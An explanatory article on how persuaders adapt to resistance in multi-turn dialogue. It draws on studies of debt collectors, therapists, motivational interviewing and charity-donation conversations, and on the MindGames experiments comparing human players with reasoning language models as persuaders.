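# Persuasion strategies in multi-turn dialogue and whether language models adapt them to resistance

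## What persuasion over several turns is, and what resistance looks like

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. A poster carries one fixed message for everyone who walks past, but in a conversation the persuader can use the other person's answers to decide what to do next. Researchers call this multi-turn persuasion, where a turn is one party's contribution before the other takes over.

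Suppose a hospital volunteer phones three people and asks each to register as a blood donor. Dana snaps that hospitals profit from blood and that she is tired of strangers telling her what to do. Omar says he has never thought about it and sees no reason to start now. Ruth says it's a wonderful idea and that she has been meaning to register for years, but she asks the volunteer to call back after the holidays and then asks about parking. Most research on the subject deals with some version of these three responses.

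The volunteer is the persuader, and Dana, Omar and Ruth are the targets (some papers call them "persuadees"). A tactic is a kind of persuasive move, such as quoting figures on blood shortages, asking Ruth what worries her, or telling Dana that the choice is hers. A strategy is the volunteer's plan for choosing tactics over the whole call. Resistance is anything a target does that keeps the attempt from working. Dana's resistance is hostile, Omar's is indifferent and Ruth's is avoidant.

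That definition of resistance is deliberately wide. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, separate motivated resistance, in which people actively try to keep their present attitude, from outcome resistance, which is the lack of any change. Omar may show only outcome resistance, since he isn't defending anything and perhaps the volunteer's speech was dull.

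Real conversations contain less open resistance than these phone calls suggest. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, labelled 530 online conversations in which one paid worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to Save the Children. They sorted the targets' utterances into seven kinds of resistance and a category for everything else.

| What the target does | Example | Share of targets' utterances |
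|---|---|---|
| Asks for information | What share of the money reaches the children? | 7.2% |
| States a personal preference | Would sooner volunteer time | 2.5% |
| Argues back | Richer people should give | 2.3% |
| Attacks the source | Doubts where the money will go | 2.2% |
| Hesitates | Must wait for the next pay cheque | 1.8% |
| Pleads own circumstances | Has children to support | 1.6% |
| Refuses flatly | Not today | 0.9% |
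| None of these | Greetings, agreement, small talk | 81.6% |

How much people resist depends a good deal on the setting. In the 800 bargaining conversations that the same researchers labelled, where both sides expected to haggle, resisting moves made up about 43% of what buyers said.

The charity conversations also show how hard resistance can be to spot. Questions are the most common resisting move, but a question may only express curiosity. In one conversation, a promise to check out the charity is labeled as hesitance, while a later promise to consider donating gets no resistance label. None of the seven moves quite fits Omar, who doesn't care. Still, Dutt and colleagues found that the targets' resisting moves predicted donations better than the persuaders' tactics did. This is partly because a flat refusal is nearly the same as not donating, but the finding suggests that persuaders can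 gain from listening to their targets.

### What may lie behind the behaviour

People can resist persuasion in the same way for different reasons. Fransen and colleagues name three motives for resisting: a threat to one's freedom, reluctance to change, and fear of deception. They also sort resisting behaviour into four groups: avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way, and strengthening one's own view or confidence. They expect that fear of deception mainly produces contesting, but that any of the three motives can produce avoidance. They propose these links but found no study that had tested how different motives lead to different behaviours. The target's behaviour therefore gives a persuader only a clue to the motive.

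Reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Reactance probably explains hostility like Dana's, though a person who feels pressured may also just hang up. In the worst case, the attempt backfires, as when someone refuses a flu vaccine because they read a message urging them to get it. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect.

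Researchers measure reactance by questionnaire. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomised trial with 4,013 participants, asked people whether the message had tried to pressure them or make a decision for them, how irritated or angry it made them, and how negative their thoughts were while watching. The question about pressure is needed because a message can anger people for other reasons. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) gives grammatical errors and a poor choice of font as examples.

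The effects are real but modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies and finds a correlation of .20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between anger and persuasion is −.23, meaning that angrier people tend to be persuaded less. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 10,658 people and broadly supports reactance theory, though results differ widely between studies. This work mostly concerns the effect of messages, so it can't settle how reactance builds up or fades over a conversation.

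An entrenched belief is a conviction held with great certainty. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a language model against four kinds of resistance, and they treat entrenched belief as the kind that takes evidence to shift. A person with such a belief may respond with hostile counter-arguments or refuse calmly. Even evidence doesn't always change their mind. Fransen and colleagues describe research in which committed supporters of Bill Clinton, after hearing about the Lewinsky affair, gave less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence and leadership. This let them accept the bad news and keep their overall opinion of him.

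Ambivalence means having reasons both for and against a step. It is easy to confuse with indifference, which means having no strong reasons either way. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, asked 45 people, mostly students, to rate robots and staplers from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). The averages were nearly the same, 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. But ratings of mixed feelings and indecision, also on a nine-point scale, averaged 5.70 for robots and 2.99 for staplers, so people were torn about robots but indifferent to staplers.

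One common formula makes the difference visible. Ask people how positive the good side of something is (P) and, separately, how negative the bad side is (N), and compute

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

Someone who answers 8 and 8 scores 8, which is strong ambivalence. Someone who answers 2 and 2 scores only 2, and someone with a clear preference, at 8 and 2, scores −1. On a single scale from bad to good, the ambivalent person and the indifferent one could both land in the middle. Stapels and Eyssel suggest that indifferent people may want to hear more about the benefits, while ambivalent people may want answers to their particular worries. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

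Ambivalent people often put off a decision, which is one way to relieve the discomfort of having to make it. Van Harreveld, Rutjens and colleagues (2009), in *Ambivalence and decisional conflict as a cause of psychological discomfort*, found that ambivalent people became physiologically aroused only when they had to take a side. Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld (2026), in *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping*, describe a similar pattern in daily life, where mixed feelings lie dormant until a decision comes up. If this is true of Ruth, the volunteer's request is itself what makes her uncomfortable, and asking again more firmly could easily add to her discomfort.

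Inoculation means becoming resistant to an argument after seeing a weak form of it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A typical inoculating message warns people that someone will challenge their view, then presents a weak version of the challenge with a rebuttal. The warning has to make people feel that their position is vulnerable, but more alarm doesn't necessarily bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes this sense of threat as a threshold that a message has to reach. Most current work uses inoculation against misinformation. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculating games and videos consistently helped people tell credible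 from manipulative content.

In conversation, a quick, practised rebuttal may result from inoculation. A persuader could conceivably inoculate the target by accident, by opening with a weak argument that the target refutes. The experiments on prepared messages don't establish that this happens, or that repetition alone has the same effect.

So Dana's outburst could be reactance, a settled belief about hospitals and money, or the effect of something she read last month that prepared her to resist a call like this. Telling her that the choice is hers might help if it is reactance, but does little to change a settled belief.

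### Three tests of adaptation

Adaptation is a change of tactic that the target's behaviour causes and that suits that behaviour. Three questions test for it.

We can test whether a persuader adapts to resistance by comparing what they do after it with what they do at the same point in the conversation when the target is friendly or resists in a different way. Counting different tactics isn't enough, because a volunteer following a fixed script of statistics, a sad story and a direct request uses a new tactic every turn, whatever the target says.

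The fit test is whether the new tactic suits the kind of resistance. Applying it requires a standard for which tactics suit which kinds of resistance. Researchers take that standard from psychological theory or from practitioners such as therapists, and either source could be wrong.

The hardest test to run is whether fitting tactics to the target improves the result. Easy targets can make a persuader look skilful because they give clear signals and were likely to agree anyway. A convincing study compares matched tactics with unmatched ones on similar targets, ideally by assigning the tactics at random.

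In an invented example, half the targets respond mainly to evidence and the other half mainly to choice-framing, which means stressing that the decision is the target's.

| Invented acceptance rates | Evidence | Choice-framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-responsive half | 50% | 10% |
| Choice-responsive half | 10% | 50% |

A persuader who uses evidence on everyone wins 30% of the time, the average of 50 and 10. Choice-framing for everyone also wins 30%. Perfect matching wins 50%. Real persuaders have to guess, so let q be the proportion of targets in each half whom the persuader diagnoses correctly. The success rate is then

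50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q percent.

A persuader who diagnoses correctly three times in four wins 40%, achieving half of the possible gain over a fixed tactic. One who is right half the time wins 30%, the same as with a fixed tactic. Below that accuracy, adapting does worse than a fixed tactic, so a persuader who is right one time in four wins 20%.

Adapting helps only if the two halves need different tactics. With different invented figures, evidence might persuade 50% of one half and 40% of the other, while choice-framing persuades 10% and 20%. Evidence is then the best tactic for everybody, and using it throughout persuades 45% overall, the same as with perfect knowledge of every target. A persuader who still uses choice-framing on targets diagnosed as belonging to the second half, with three in four diagnosed correctly as before, persuades only 32.5%. Never adapting may therefore be sensible.

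Extra turns also complicate the payoff test. In the original table, the persuader could try both tactics on every target, one after the other. If the attempts are independent and the first doesn't make the second less effective, 55% of targets accept at some point (1 − 0.5 × 0.9). That is more than perfect matching achieves with a single attempt, and it requires no diagnosis. A success rate that climbs over a conversation is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless the comparison persuader gets the same number of tries.

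### Language models, simulated targets and outcomes

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce likely next words, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from, which can include a question, a set of rules or a character to play. A simulated target is a language model prompted to play the person being persuaded, for instance a patient who distrusts doctors and hates pressure. The persuader, human or model, normally sees only the conversation and has to infer from it what the target is like.

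Simulated targets are cheap, and researchers can test many persuaders on the same one. They also know why the target is resisting, because the reason is in the prompt, which makes the fit test much easier to score. But Liu and colleagues complain that simulated targets are often either too compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. Detailed instructions may help, but if the prompt tells the target to soften when the persuader offers a choice, the success of choice-framing partly reflects the prompt. Testing whether people react the same way requires human targets.

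The most common measure of success is an attitude scale. People rate their agreement with a claim before and after the conversation, and the researcher compares the two ratings. Scales differ in length, so studies often report the change in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from the average. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 5 points is 0.25 standard deviations. The effect size d usually refers to a difference expressed this way. The difference in mixed feelings between robots and staplers had a d of 1.41, which is very large.

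*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had 255 people each hold a four-turn conversation with GPT-5 and recorded their beliefs before, during and after it. Ratings taken only before and after a conversation show little about what happened in between. Two people may end with the same belief even though one changed steadily and the other swung back after a clumsy argument. The beliefs recorded during the conversation matter for questions about adaptation because they can show which persuasive move came just before a change.

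Other studies record whether the target accepts, accepts on a condition, refuses or leaves the matter open. The strictest measure is behaviour. In the charity conversations, any donation came out of the target's own pay. These measures can easily give different results. Ruth would probably rate blood donation highly and might even agree on the phone to give blood, but she could still fail to donate.

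## How people respond to resistance: bill collectors, therapists and charity appeals

Few people meet as much resistance at work as bill collectors. The debtors they phone may shout, cry, react with indifference or cheerfully promise a cheque that never comes. In 1991 the organisational psychologist Robert Sutton published a study of how one American collection agency taught its staff to handle such calls. He interviewed collectors and managers, watched them at work, went through the training and made collection calls himself.

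### Emotions on demand

The agency's managers wanted collectors to convey urgency, which meant sounding tense and slightly irritated. They hired people who seemed easy to rouse, and supervisors monitored calls to check that collectors sounded urgent. Urgency was the default, but new collectors also learned to adjust it to the debtor's mood.

| How the debtor sounds | What the collector should show | Why |
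|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, or friendly but in no hurry | Stronger irritation, even anger | A debtor who isn't worried has little reason to pay |
| Angry | Calm and neutrality | The debtor has to cool down before talking about money |
| Distressed | Warmth and reassurance | The debtor is worried already and needs help to think about paying |

The rules seem designed to make every debtor worried enough to pay but calm enough to discuss how. A collector who follows them changes tactics in response to what the debtor does.

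The rules also go against instinct, which collectors found hard. They had to stay calm with debtors who insulted them and sound annoyed with pleasant ones whom they felt guilty about pressing. They coped with the insults by cursing or joking after they hung up, and with the guilt by keeping an emotional distance from debtors. A persuader who follows instinct can easily fail the fit test, as a volunteer would by snapping back at Dana.

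Sutton's study shows what one agency taught and rewarded, which may not be what gets debts paid. Better evidence on that comes from a study that coded 5,561 exchanges in 192 phone calls between credit collectors and debtors. Collectors were best at getting debtors to discuss terms when they threatened unresponsive debtors who showed no negative emotion and encouraged debtors who showed it. This closely matches the agency's rules. But the collectors chose whom to threaten, so they may have threatened only debtors who already sounded close to giving in. Debtors who discussed terms also may not have paid.

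A persuader can also switch emotions without adapting. *The Gendering of Emotional Flexibility* (Tufail and Polletta, 2015) describes interviews in which bill collectors and police interrogators explained their "good cop, bad cop" routines. Usually one partner was friendly and the other hostile, though sometimes one person played both parts. Partners who agree on their roles beforehand are following a script, but it may still work. The paper cites a 1971 experiment in which alternating anger with warmth was the most effective way to negotiate. If contrast is persuasive in itself, a persuader who keeps changing tone may succeed without reading the target correctly.

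Tufail and Polletta's own research took place in firms that negotiate with creditors on behalf of people in debt. The negotiators were all women, and their employers praised them for moving quickly between sympathy, neutrality, anger and flirtation. How much this flexibility achieved is unclear, because creditors had a good reason to settle with almost anyone who phoned. A settlement brought in 40–80% of the value of an unpaid debt, while selling the debt to a collection agency usually brought in 10–20%.

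In *Helping you to pay us*, Harrington (2018) studied the training materials of a British utility company where Harrington had worked as a debt collector. The company told its collectors to press for payment and build rapport in the same call, using a prescribed style that left them little room to adapt. Harrington argues that this combination can cause friction, because debtors and collectors expect different treatment from each other, and recommends giving collectors more freedom. The paper analyses what the company prescribed, so it can't show whether collectors with more freedom would recover more money.

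### Confrontation in therapy

Confrontation is riskier for a persuader who needs the target to come back. *Observation of client resistance*, a study from the Oregon Social Learning Center, followed 27 families who had sought help with managing their children, 18 of whom completed treatment. The researchers coded how much clients resisted in videotaped sessions, and these scores were related to whether a family finished.

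The therapists may have caused some of this resistance. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded videotaped sessions to see what therapists did just before a client became noncompliant. Clients were more likely to resist right after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to after the therapist supported them or helped them keep talking.

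These figures alone can't show which came first, because a therapist may lecture a client who is already being difficult. Patterson and Forgatch therefore ran a second study, in which therapists deliberately varied how much they taught and confronted clients. They used an ABAB reversal design, in which a researcher measures a person under ordinary conditions (A), introduces a change (B), removes it, and introduces it again, so that each client serves as their own comparison. If resistance rises in both B periods and falls in between, the client's personality can't explain the pattern, and a passing bad mood is unlikely to, because it would have to coincide with the change twice. More teaching and confronting did produce more noncompliance.

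Patterson and Forgatch saw a paradox for behaviour therapists, because teaching provokes resistance but is a large part of their work. A therapist who never taught parents anything would presumably meet less resistance but also achieve less. The experiment measured only what clients did in the session, so it doesn't show how much resistance a therapist should risk to teach something useful.

Later evidence is less consistent. Reynolds (1998), in *Empirical studies of noncompliance to behavioral therapy*, randomly assigned undergraduates to learn muscle relaxation from either a directive or a supportive instructor. The supportive group enjoyed the training more and did more of their homework, but the two groups resisted about equally during the session. Reynolds also observed six mothers, each over six sessions of parent training. Overall, mothers with more supportive therapists resisted less,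 but the mothers resisted more often right after a supportive remark than right after a directive one.

That looks like the reverse of what Patterson and Forgatch found, but another of Reynolds's results may explain it. The therapists tended to respond with support when a mother resisted. In an invented example, a mother has as many good stretches as bad ones, and support always helps her.

| | Bad stretch | Good stretch |
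|---|---|---|
| She resists after a directive remark | 40% | 10% |
| She resists after a supportive remark | 30% | 5% |
| Share of the therapist's remarks that are supportive | 80% | 20% |

Over the whole treatment, she resists after 25% of supportive remarks (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5) and 16% of directive ones (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10). Support looks harmful because the therapist offers it mostly when she needs it. Raw comparisons of tactics in recorded conversations can mislead in the same way, and they can be more misleading the better the persuader adapts.

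A meta-analysis of psychotherapy studies found that clients with little resistance did best with directive treatment, while highly resistant clients did best with non-directive treatment. The effect was large (d = 0.82). However, the studies mostly treated resistance as a lasting trait, so a therapist could choose a style at the first session and never change it. The finding therefore supports matching tactics to the person more than changing them mid-conversation.

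### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about changing. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, for problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is based on the idea that if the counsellor argues for change, an ambivalent client is likely to argue against it, and may come to believe those arguments more firmly by saying them aloud. The counsellor therefore tries to get the client to argue for change.

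A session usually begins with open questions, which a client can't answer with yes or no. The counsellor might ask "What do you make of your drinking these days?" rather than "Do you drink too much?" The counsellor then offers reflections, which are short statements of what the client seems to mean. A reflection may rephrase the client's point or guess at something unspoken. With an ambivalent client, it often includes both sides, as in "The wine helps you sleep, and you don't like needing it."

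Next the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change. Practitioners call statements in favour of change "change talk" and statements in favour of staying put "sustain talk". When the client offers change talk, the counsellor asks for more. One common technique is to ask how important the change is on a scale from 0 to 10. If the client answers 4, the counsellor asks why it isn't 0, which prompts the client to give reasons to change, whereas asking why it isn't 10 would prompt sustain talk.

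When the client resists, the counsellor doesn't argue. They may reflect the objection, say the decision belongs to the client, or change the subject. They treat resistance as a sign that they have gone too fast and should try something else. They ask permission before giving advice, and they don't start planning until the client seems ready.

A volunteer might call Ruth, who has been meaning to register as a blood donor for years, and ask why the idea has stayed with her. Ruth answers that strangers' blood saved her father after an accident, but that this isn't a good month. The volunteer replies, "You'd like to do that for somebody else's father, and something about it puts you off," where a pushier caller would ask which month is better. Ruth admits that she once fainted at the sight of a needle, but says it's silly because the whole thing takes ten minutes. The volunteer asks what would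 make those ten minutes easier, and Ruth says she could bring her sister. Ruth has now given the reason for donating, named the obstacle and suggested a way round it.

A collector trained by Sutton's agency would have treated Ruth differently, since she is friendly and in no hurry. The collector would also have tried to alarm Omar, while a motivational interviewer would ask him what he knows about blood donation and accept it if he didn't care. Both the collector and the interviewer would stay calm with Dana. So the two professions largely agree on how to treat hostile targets but disagree on indifferent and avoidant ones. This is partly because a collector has a legal claim and something to threaten with, while the volunteer has neither. Motivational interviewing is also supposed to serve the client's interests, while a collection call serves the creditor's.

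In 1993 Miller, Benefield and Tonigan reported a trial with 42 problem drinkers. Some went on a waiting list, and the others received feedback on their drinking from a counsellor who was either confrontational or client-centred. The confrontational style produced more resistance, and because the researchers assigned the styles at random, this is evidence that the style caused the difference. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The trial became well known for finding that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = .65). This is only a correlation, and counsellors may have confronted the heaviest or most stubborn drinkers most.

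Larger reviews find that motivational interviewing has a modest benefit. Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations against weak comparisons such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Against other specific treatments, the difference was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Motivational interviewing often takes only one to four sessions, though, so matching a longer treatment is still a useful result. A 2023 Cochrane review of 93 studies on substance use found that its advantage over no treatment shrank from 0.48 standard deviations just after treatment to about 0.12 in the longer term.

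There is better evidence that the method works than for the explanation of why it works. In 2014 Magill and colleagues pooled studies that had coded what counsellors and clients said. Counsellors who kept to the method heard more change talk, as the theory predicts, but change talk did not predict whether clients later changed. Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, so the benefit may come more from not provoking objections than from drawing out reasons to change. Counsellors can now practise on language models that play resistant clients, and anyone who scores that practice has to decide whether to reward eliciting change talk or avoiding sustain talk.

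### What predicts a donation

Unlike collectors and counsellors, most persuaders have no training, and the charity conversations described earlier show what such people do. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 of these conversations from paid online workers, who were amateurs compared with the professional fundraisers in a 2026 contest against AI. The researchers labelled the persuaders' tactics by hand in 300 conversations, using ten categories.

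Seven of the ten strategies are appeals. The persuader can argue from evidence, appeal to emotion, cite the charity's credentials, tell a personal story, explain how the donation works, promise to donate too, or ask for a small sum before a larger one (the "foot-in-the-door" tactic). In the other three, the inquiries, the persuader asks whether the target knows the charity, what they think of it, or what experience they have of giving. The inquiries resemble a counsellor's open questions, although a persuader may ask them only to lead into the pitch.

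Dutt and colleagues added labels for how targets resisted. Four of them practised on 12 conversations until they agreed well (a kappa of 0.787, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), then divided up the rest. They also estimated how strongly each type of resistance was associated with refusing to donate. In the table below, a positive number means that more frequent use went with more refusals, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results. The examples apply each type to the blood drive.

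| Resisting move | Invented example | Link with refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses flatly | "No, thank you." | 0.843* |
| Hesitates | "Try me after the holidays." | 0.344 |
| Asks for information | "Who gets the blood?" | 0.180* |
| States a personal preference | "I'd sooner help at the shelter." | 0.153 |
| Pleads own circumstances | "I'm looking after three children." | 0.103 |
| Attacks the source | "Hospitals make money from this." | 0.043 |
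| Argues back | "Younger people should do it." | −0.014 |

The bottom two rows are the most interesting. Targets who attacked the charity or argued back were not reliably more likely to refuse. Questions were a worse sign. Dutt and colleagues suggest that some targets ask where the money goes in order to find a reason to say no, such as preferring to help children in their own country. If so, a persuader who answers every question fully may be giving them that reason.

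To compare the two sides, Dutt and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether the target would donate. Its input was the sequence of labels for the moves, without the words. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.588 with the persuader's moves, 0.618 with the target's and 0.646 with both.

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 100 targets donate, and that a program predicts 60 donations, of which 40 are correct. Its precision for donations is 40/60, or 67%, which is the share of its predictions that came true. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, which is the share of real donations it caught. F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

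F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For donations this gives 0.73. The program also predicted 40 refusals, 30 of them correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for refusals. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, or 0.70. It is useful because a program that always predicts the same outcome gets a low score. In the full collection, 53.6% of targets donated, so a program that always predicted a donation would be right more than half the time but would get a macro-F1 of only 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

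All three results are modest compared with a coin flip. The target's moves beat the persuader's by only 0.03. The gap was wider in the bargaining conversations, where the buyer's moves scored 0.618 and the seller's 0.462. Adding the seller's moves to the buyer's slightly lowered the score. Buyers resisted more often than sellers did, so there was more resistance to learn from.

To use this information, a persuader has to notice resistance when it happens, and that proved difficult to automate. The best program that Dutt and colleagues built for labelling the charity conversations reached a macro-F1 of 0.558 across the seven moves and the "none of these" category. Its most common mistake was to miss resistance altogether. Giving it the earlier part of the conversation raised the score by only 0.036. Today's language models are far stronger than the 2021 program, but they have to interpret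 the same ambiguous remarks.

### Guilt, willingness and the direction of cause

The persuader's moves may predict so little because ten categories are too crude. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used a much finer set of 41 tactics in 11 categories. They had three language models label all 10,600 persuader turns in the 1,017 conversations. An expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels agreed with 84. The three models agreed on the exact tactic only about a third of the time, so the researchers gave more weight to findings that held for all three.

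The finer labels barely helped predict who donated. A model based on the categories of tactic each persuader used had a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, on a scale from 0 (no better than assigning every target the average chance of donating) towards 1 (perfect prediction). Given a randomly chosen donor and non-donor, this model would score the donor higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only two tactics, guilt and reciprocity, along with how positive and how interested the target sounded, did so 67% of the time.

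Guilt stood out among the tactics. One persuader, for example, asked whether the target didn't want to help while children were starving. The main model labeled 104 conversations as containing guilt, and 32.7% of them ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. Targets also replied more coldly to guilt than to almost any other tactic, and 27% of those replies sounded negative. The gap in donations was nearly the same with the other two models' labels, even though all three sets of labels agreed on only 16 guilt conversations.

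Petrova and colleagues point out that reactance theory would predict this, since guilt leaves the target less free to say no. But persuaders might also turn to guilt once the conversation is failing. The timing of the first guilt appeal somewhat supports this explanation.

| First use of guilt | Conversations | Share ending in a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
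| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

Only late guilt appeals differed significantly from no guilt after correction for multiple tests, but a persuader who uses guilt near the end has probably already heard several excuses. Early guilt is the fairer comparison because the persuader has had less time to learn what the target is like. The donation rate was 10 percentage points lower with early guilt than with no guilt, but with 37 conversations, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

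The study also adjusted for the target's average mood over the whole conversation. Among targets who sounded equally positive and interested on average, guilt appeals were still associated with lower odds of donating, by a factor of 0.60, which would reduce an even chance of donating to about 37%. But the average includes the target's mood after the guilt appeal. If guilt sours the mood and the sour mood prevents the donation, the adjustment hides part of the harm. The average may also miss a loss of interest just before the appeal, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute its effect to guilt. The result makes harm from guilt more plausible but doesn't establish it.

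The same caution applies to tactics that appear to work. Conversations in which the persuader used reciprocity, such as offering to match the target's donation, ended in a donation 72.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the rest. But in the example Petrova and colleagues give, the persuader begins by praising the target and promising to match the gift, which makes sense only if the target has already agreed to donate. Appeals to commitment and consistency also seemed to work, but the link largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for the target's mood and interest.

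Tactics may still matter despite the tiny pseudo-R². Most conversations contained four or five different tactics, and appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 72% of conversations, so recording whether a tactic occurred captures little of how the persuader used it. Averages can also hide the benefit of adapting. In the earlier invented example, evidence and choice-framing did equally well overall, so an analyst who checked which tactic went with success would find no difference and might advise persuaders not to bother choosing, even though matching the tactic to the target greatly improved the results. A weak average link between tactic and outcome is therefore equally compatible with a large benefit from adapting and with none.

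Researchers would have to randomly assign which persuaders use guilt, and when, to learn its effect. Testing whether these persuaders adapted would be easier because the labels already exist. Petrova and colleagues matched each persuasive move with the target's next reply. Matching each reply with the persuader's next move would show whether persuaders respond differently to cold and warm replies.

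## Persuading a target whose knowledge and wishes are hidden: the MindGames experiments

In most recorded conversations, nobody knows exactly what the target knew or wanted, so it is hard to tell whether the persuader judged this correctly. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* by using MindGames, a persuasion game in which the researchers set the target's knowledge and values.

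Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another party knows and wants and to act on it. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's false belief will predict that she will look in the basket. Language models often pass written versions of this test, but the test only requires predicting what a character in a story will do. MindGames is meant to test planning theory of mind, which means using an understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change what they believe or do.

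### How the game works

The persuader has eight messages, of up to 300 characters each, to get the target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target starts with five. The target scores each proposal by adding a point for each effect it likes and subtracting one for each effect it dislikes, then chooses the proposal with the highest score.

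One of the game's scenarios is about school lunches. In the invented version below, the target likes all three things and the persuader has to convince the target to choose menu A. An asterisk marks a fact that the target doesn't know at first.

| Menu | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
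| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target begins by preferring C. The persuader wins by revealing that A gives students more choice and that C costs the school money. Praising A isn't enough, because A would only tie with C, and the target keeps its initial preference in a tie. Revealing everything also fails, because the target then learns that B is better than either. Every game has this structure, so the persuader always has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

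A persuader could still win by luck. Two of the nine facts help, and the researchers' estimate of chance treats two others as fatal and the remaining five as harmless. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both helpful ones turn up among the rest. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6. With fewer facts the persuader tends to miss a helpful one, and with more they tend to reveal a fatal one.

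Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In the shown condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so one well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither. Telling the target that menu A offers more choice would then be a gamble, because a target that dislikes choice would take a point away from A. The persuader needs to ask what the target values and knows before revealing anything, because it can't take a fact back.

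### A target that responds only to relevant facts

The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, accepted every fact it was given and ignored all other arguments. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into facts and questions, but fixed rules determined the target's choice.

In the 2025 study, 124 people played 401 games against this bot. They won 29% of the games in the hidden condition and 22% in the shown condition. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, won 78% in the shown condition. In the hidden condition it did 11 percentage points worse than people and not reliably better than chance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested a stronger reasoning model, o3, and compared it with the same human games.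 o3 won 65% in the shown condition and 6% in the hidden one.

The transcripts suggest what went wrong. In one game about AI policy, the bot disliked safety controls, fast development and public trust. o3's first message praised proposal A for speeding up development and raising trust, both reasons for the bot to reject it. o3 didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message, and its fifth still praised faster progress.

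A person who won in the hidden condition began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it liked. The bot disliked everything on offer, including student achievement. The player made the mistake of arguing that A would improve achievement, but then pointed out that C increased economic competitiveness and A decreased it. The bot switched to A.

Across all games, people's success rate in the hidden condition rose from 0% after the first message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth. Extra messages did not help o1-preview. Since both had the same number of tries, this is fairly good evidence that people used the bot's answers and the model mostly didn't. The model also revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

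Human players didn't do especially well, though. Some won every game and others won none. They did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted, which is odd if their difficulty was working out what it wanted. They still asked an average of 3.4 questions per game in that condition, even though the answers were on their screens. Moore and colleagues suspect that many players had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. The results therefore show that some people can plan in this way, but may underestimate how many.

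### When the targets are people

The 2026 study also replaced the bot with people. In its second experiment, 152 participants acted as persuaders or targets. The targets received assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best suited those values. The third experiment had 79 participants, and its targets followed their own views, which a survey had recorded beforehand. Persuaders in the shown condition saw the targets' answers to some of the survey questions.

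| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, shown | Games (hidden, shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 202, 199 |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | About 200 each |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 44, 62 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 43, 35 |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% | 57, 48 |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% | 23, 18 |

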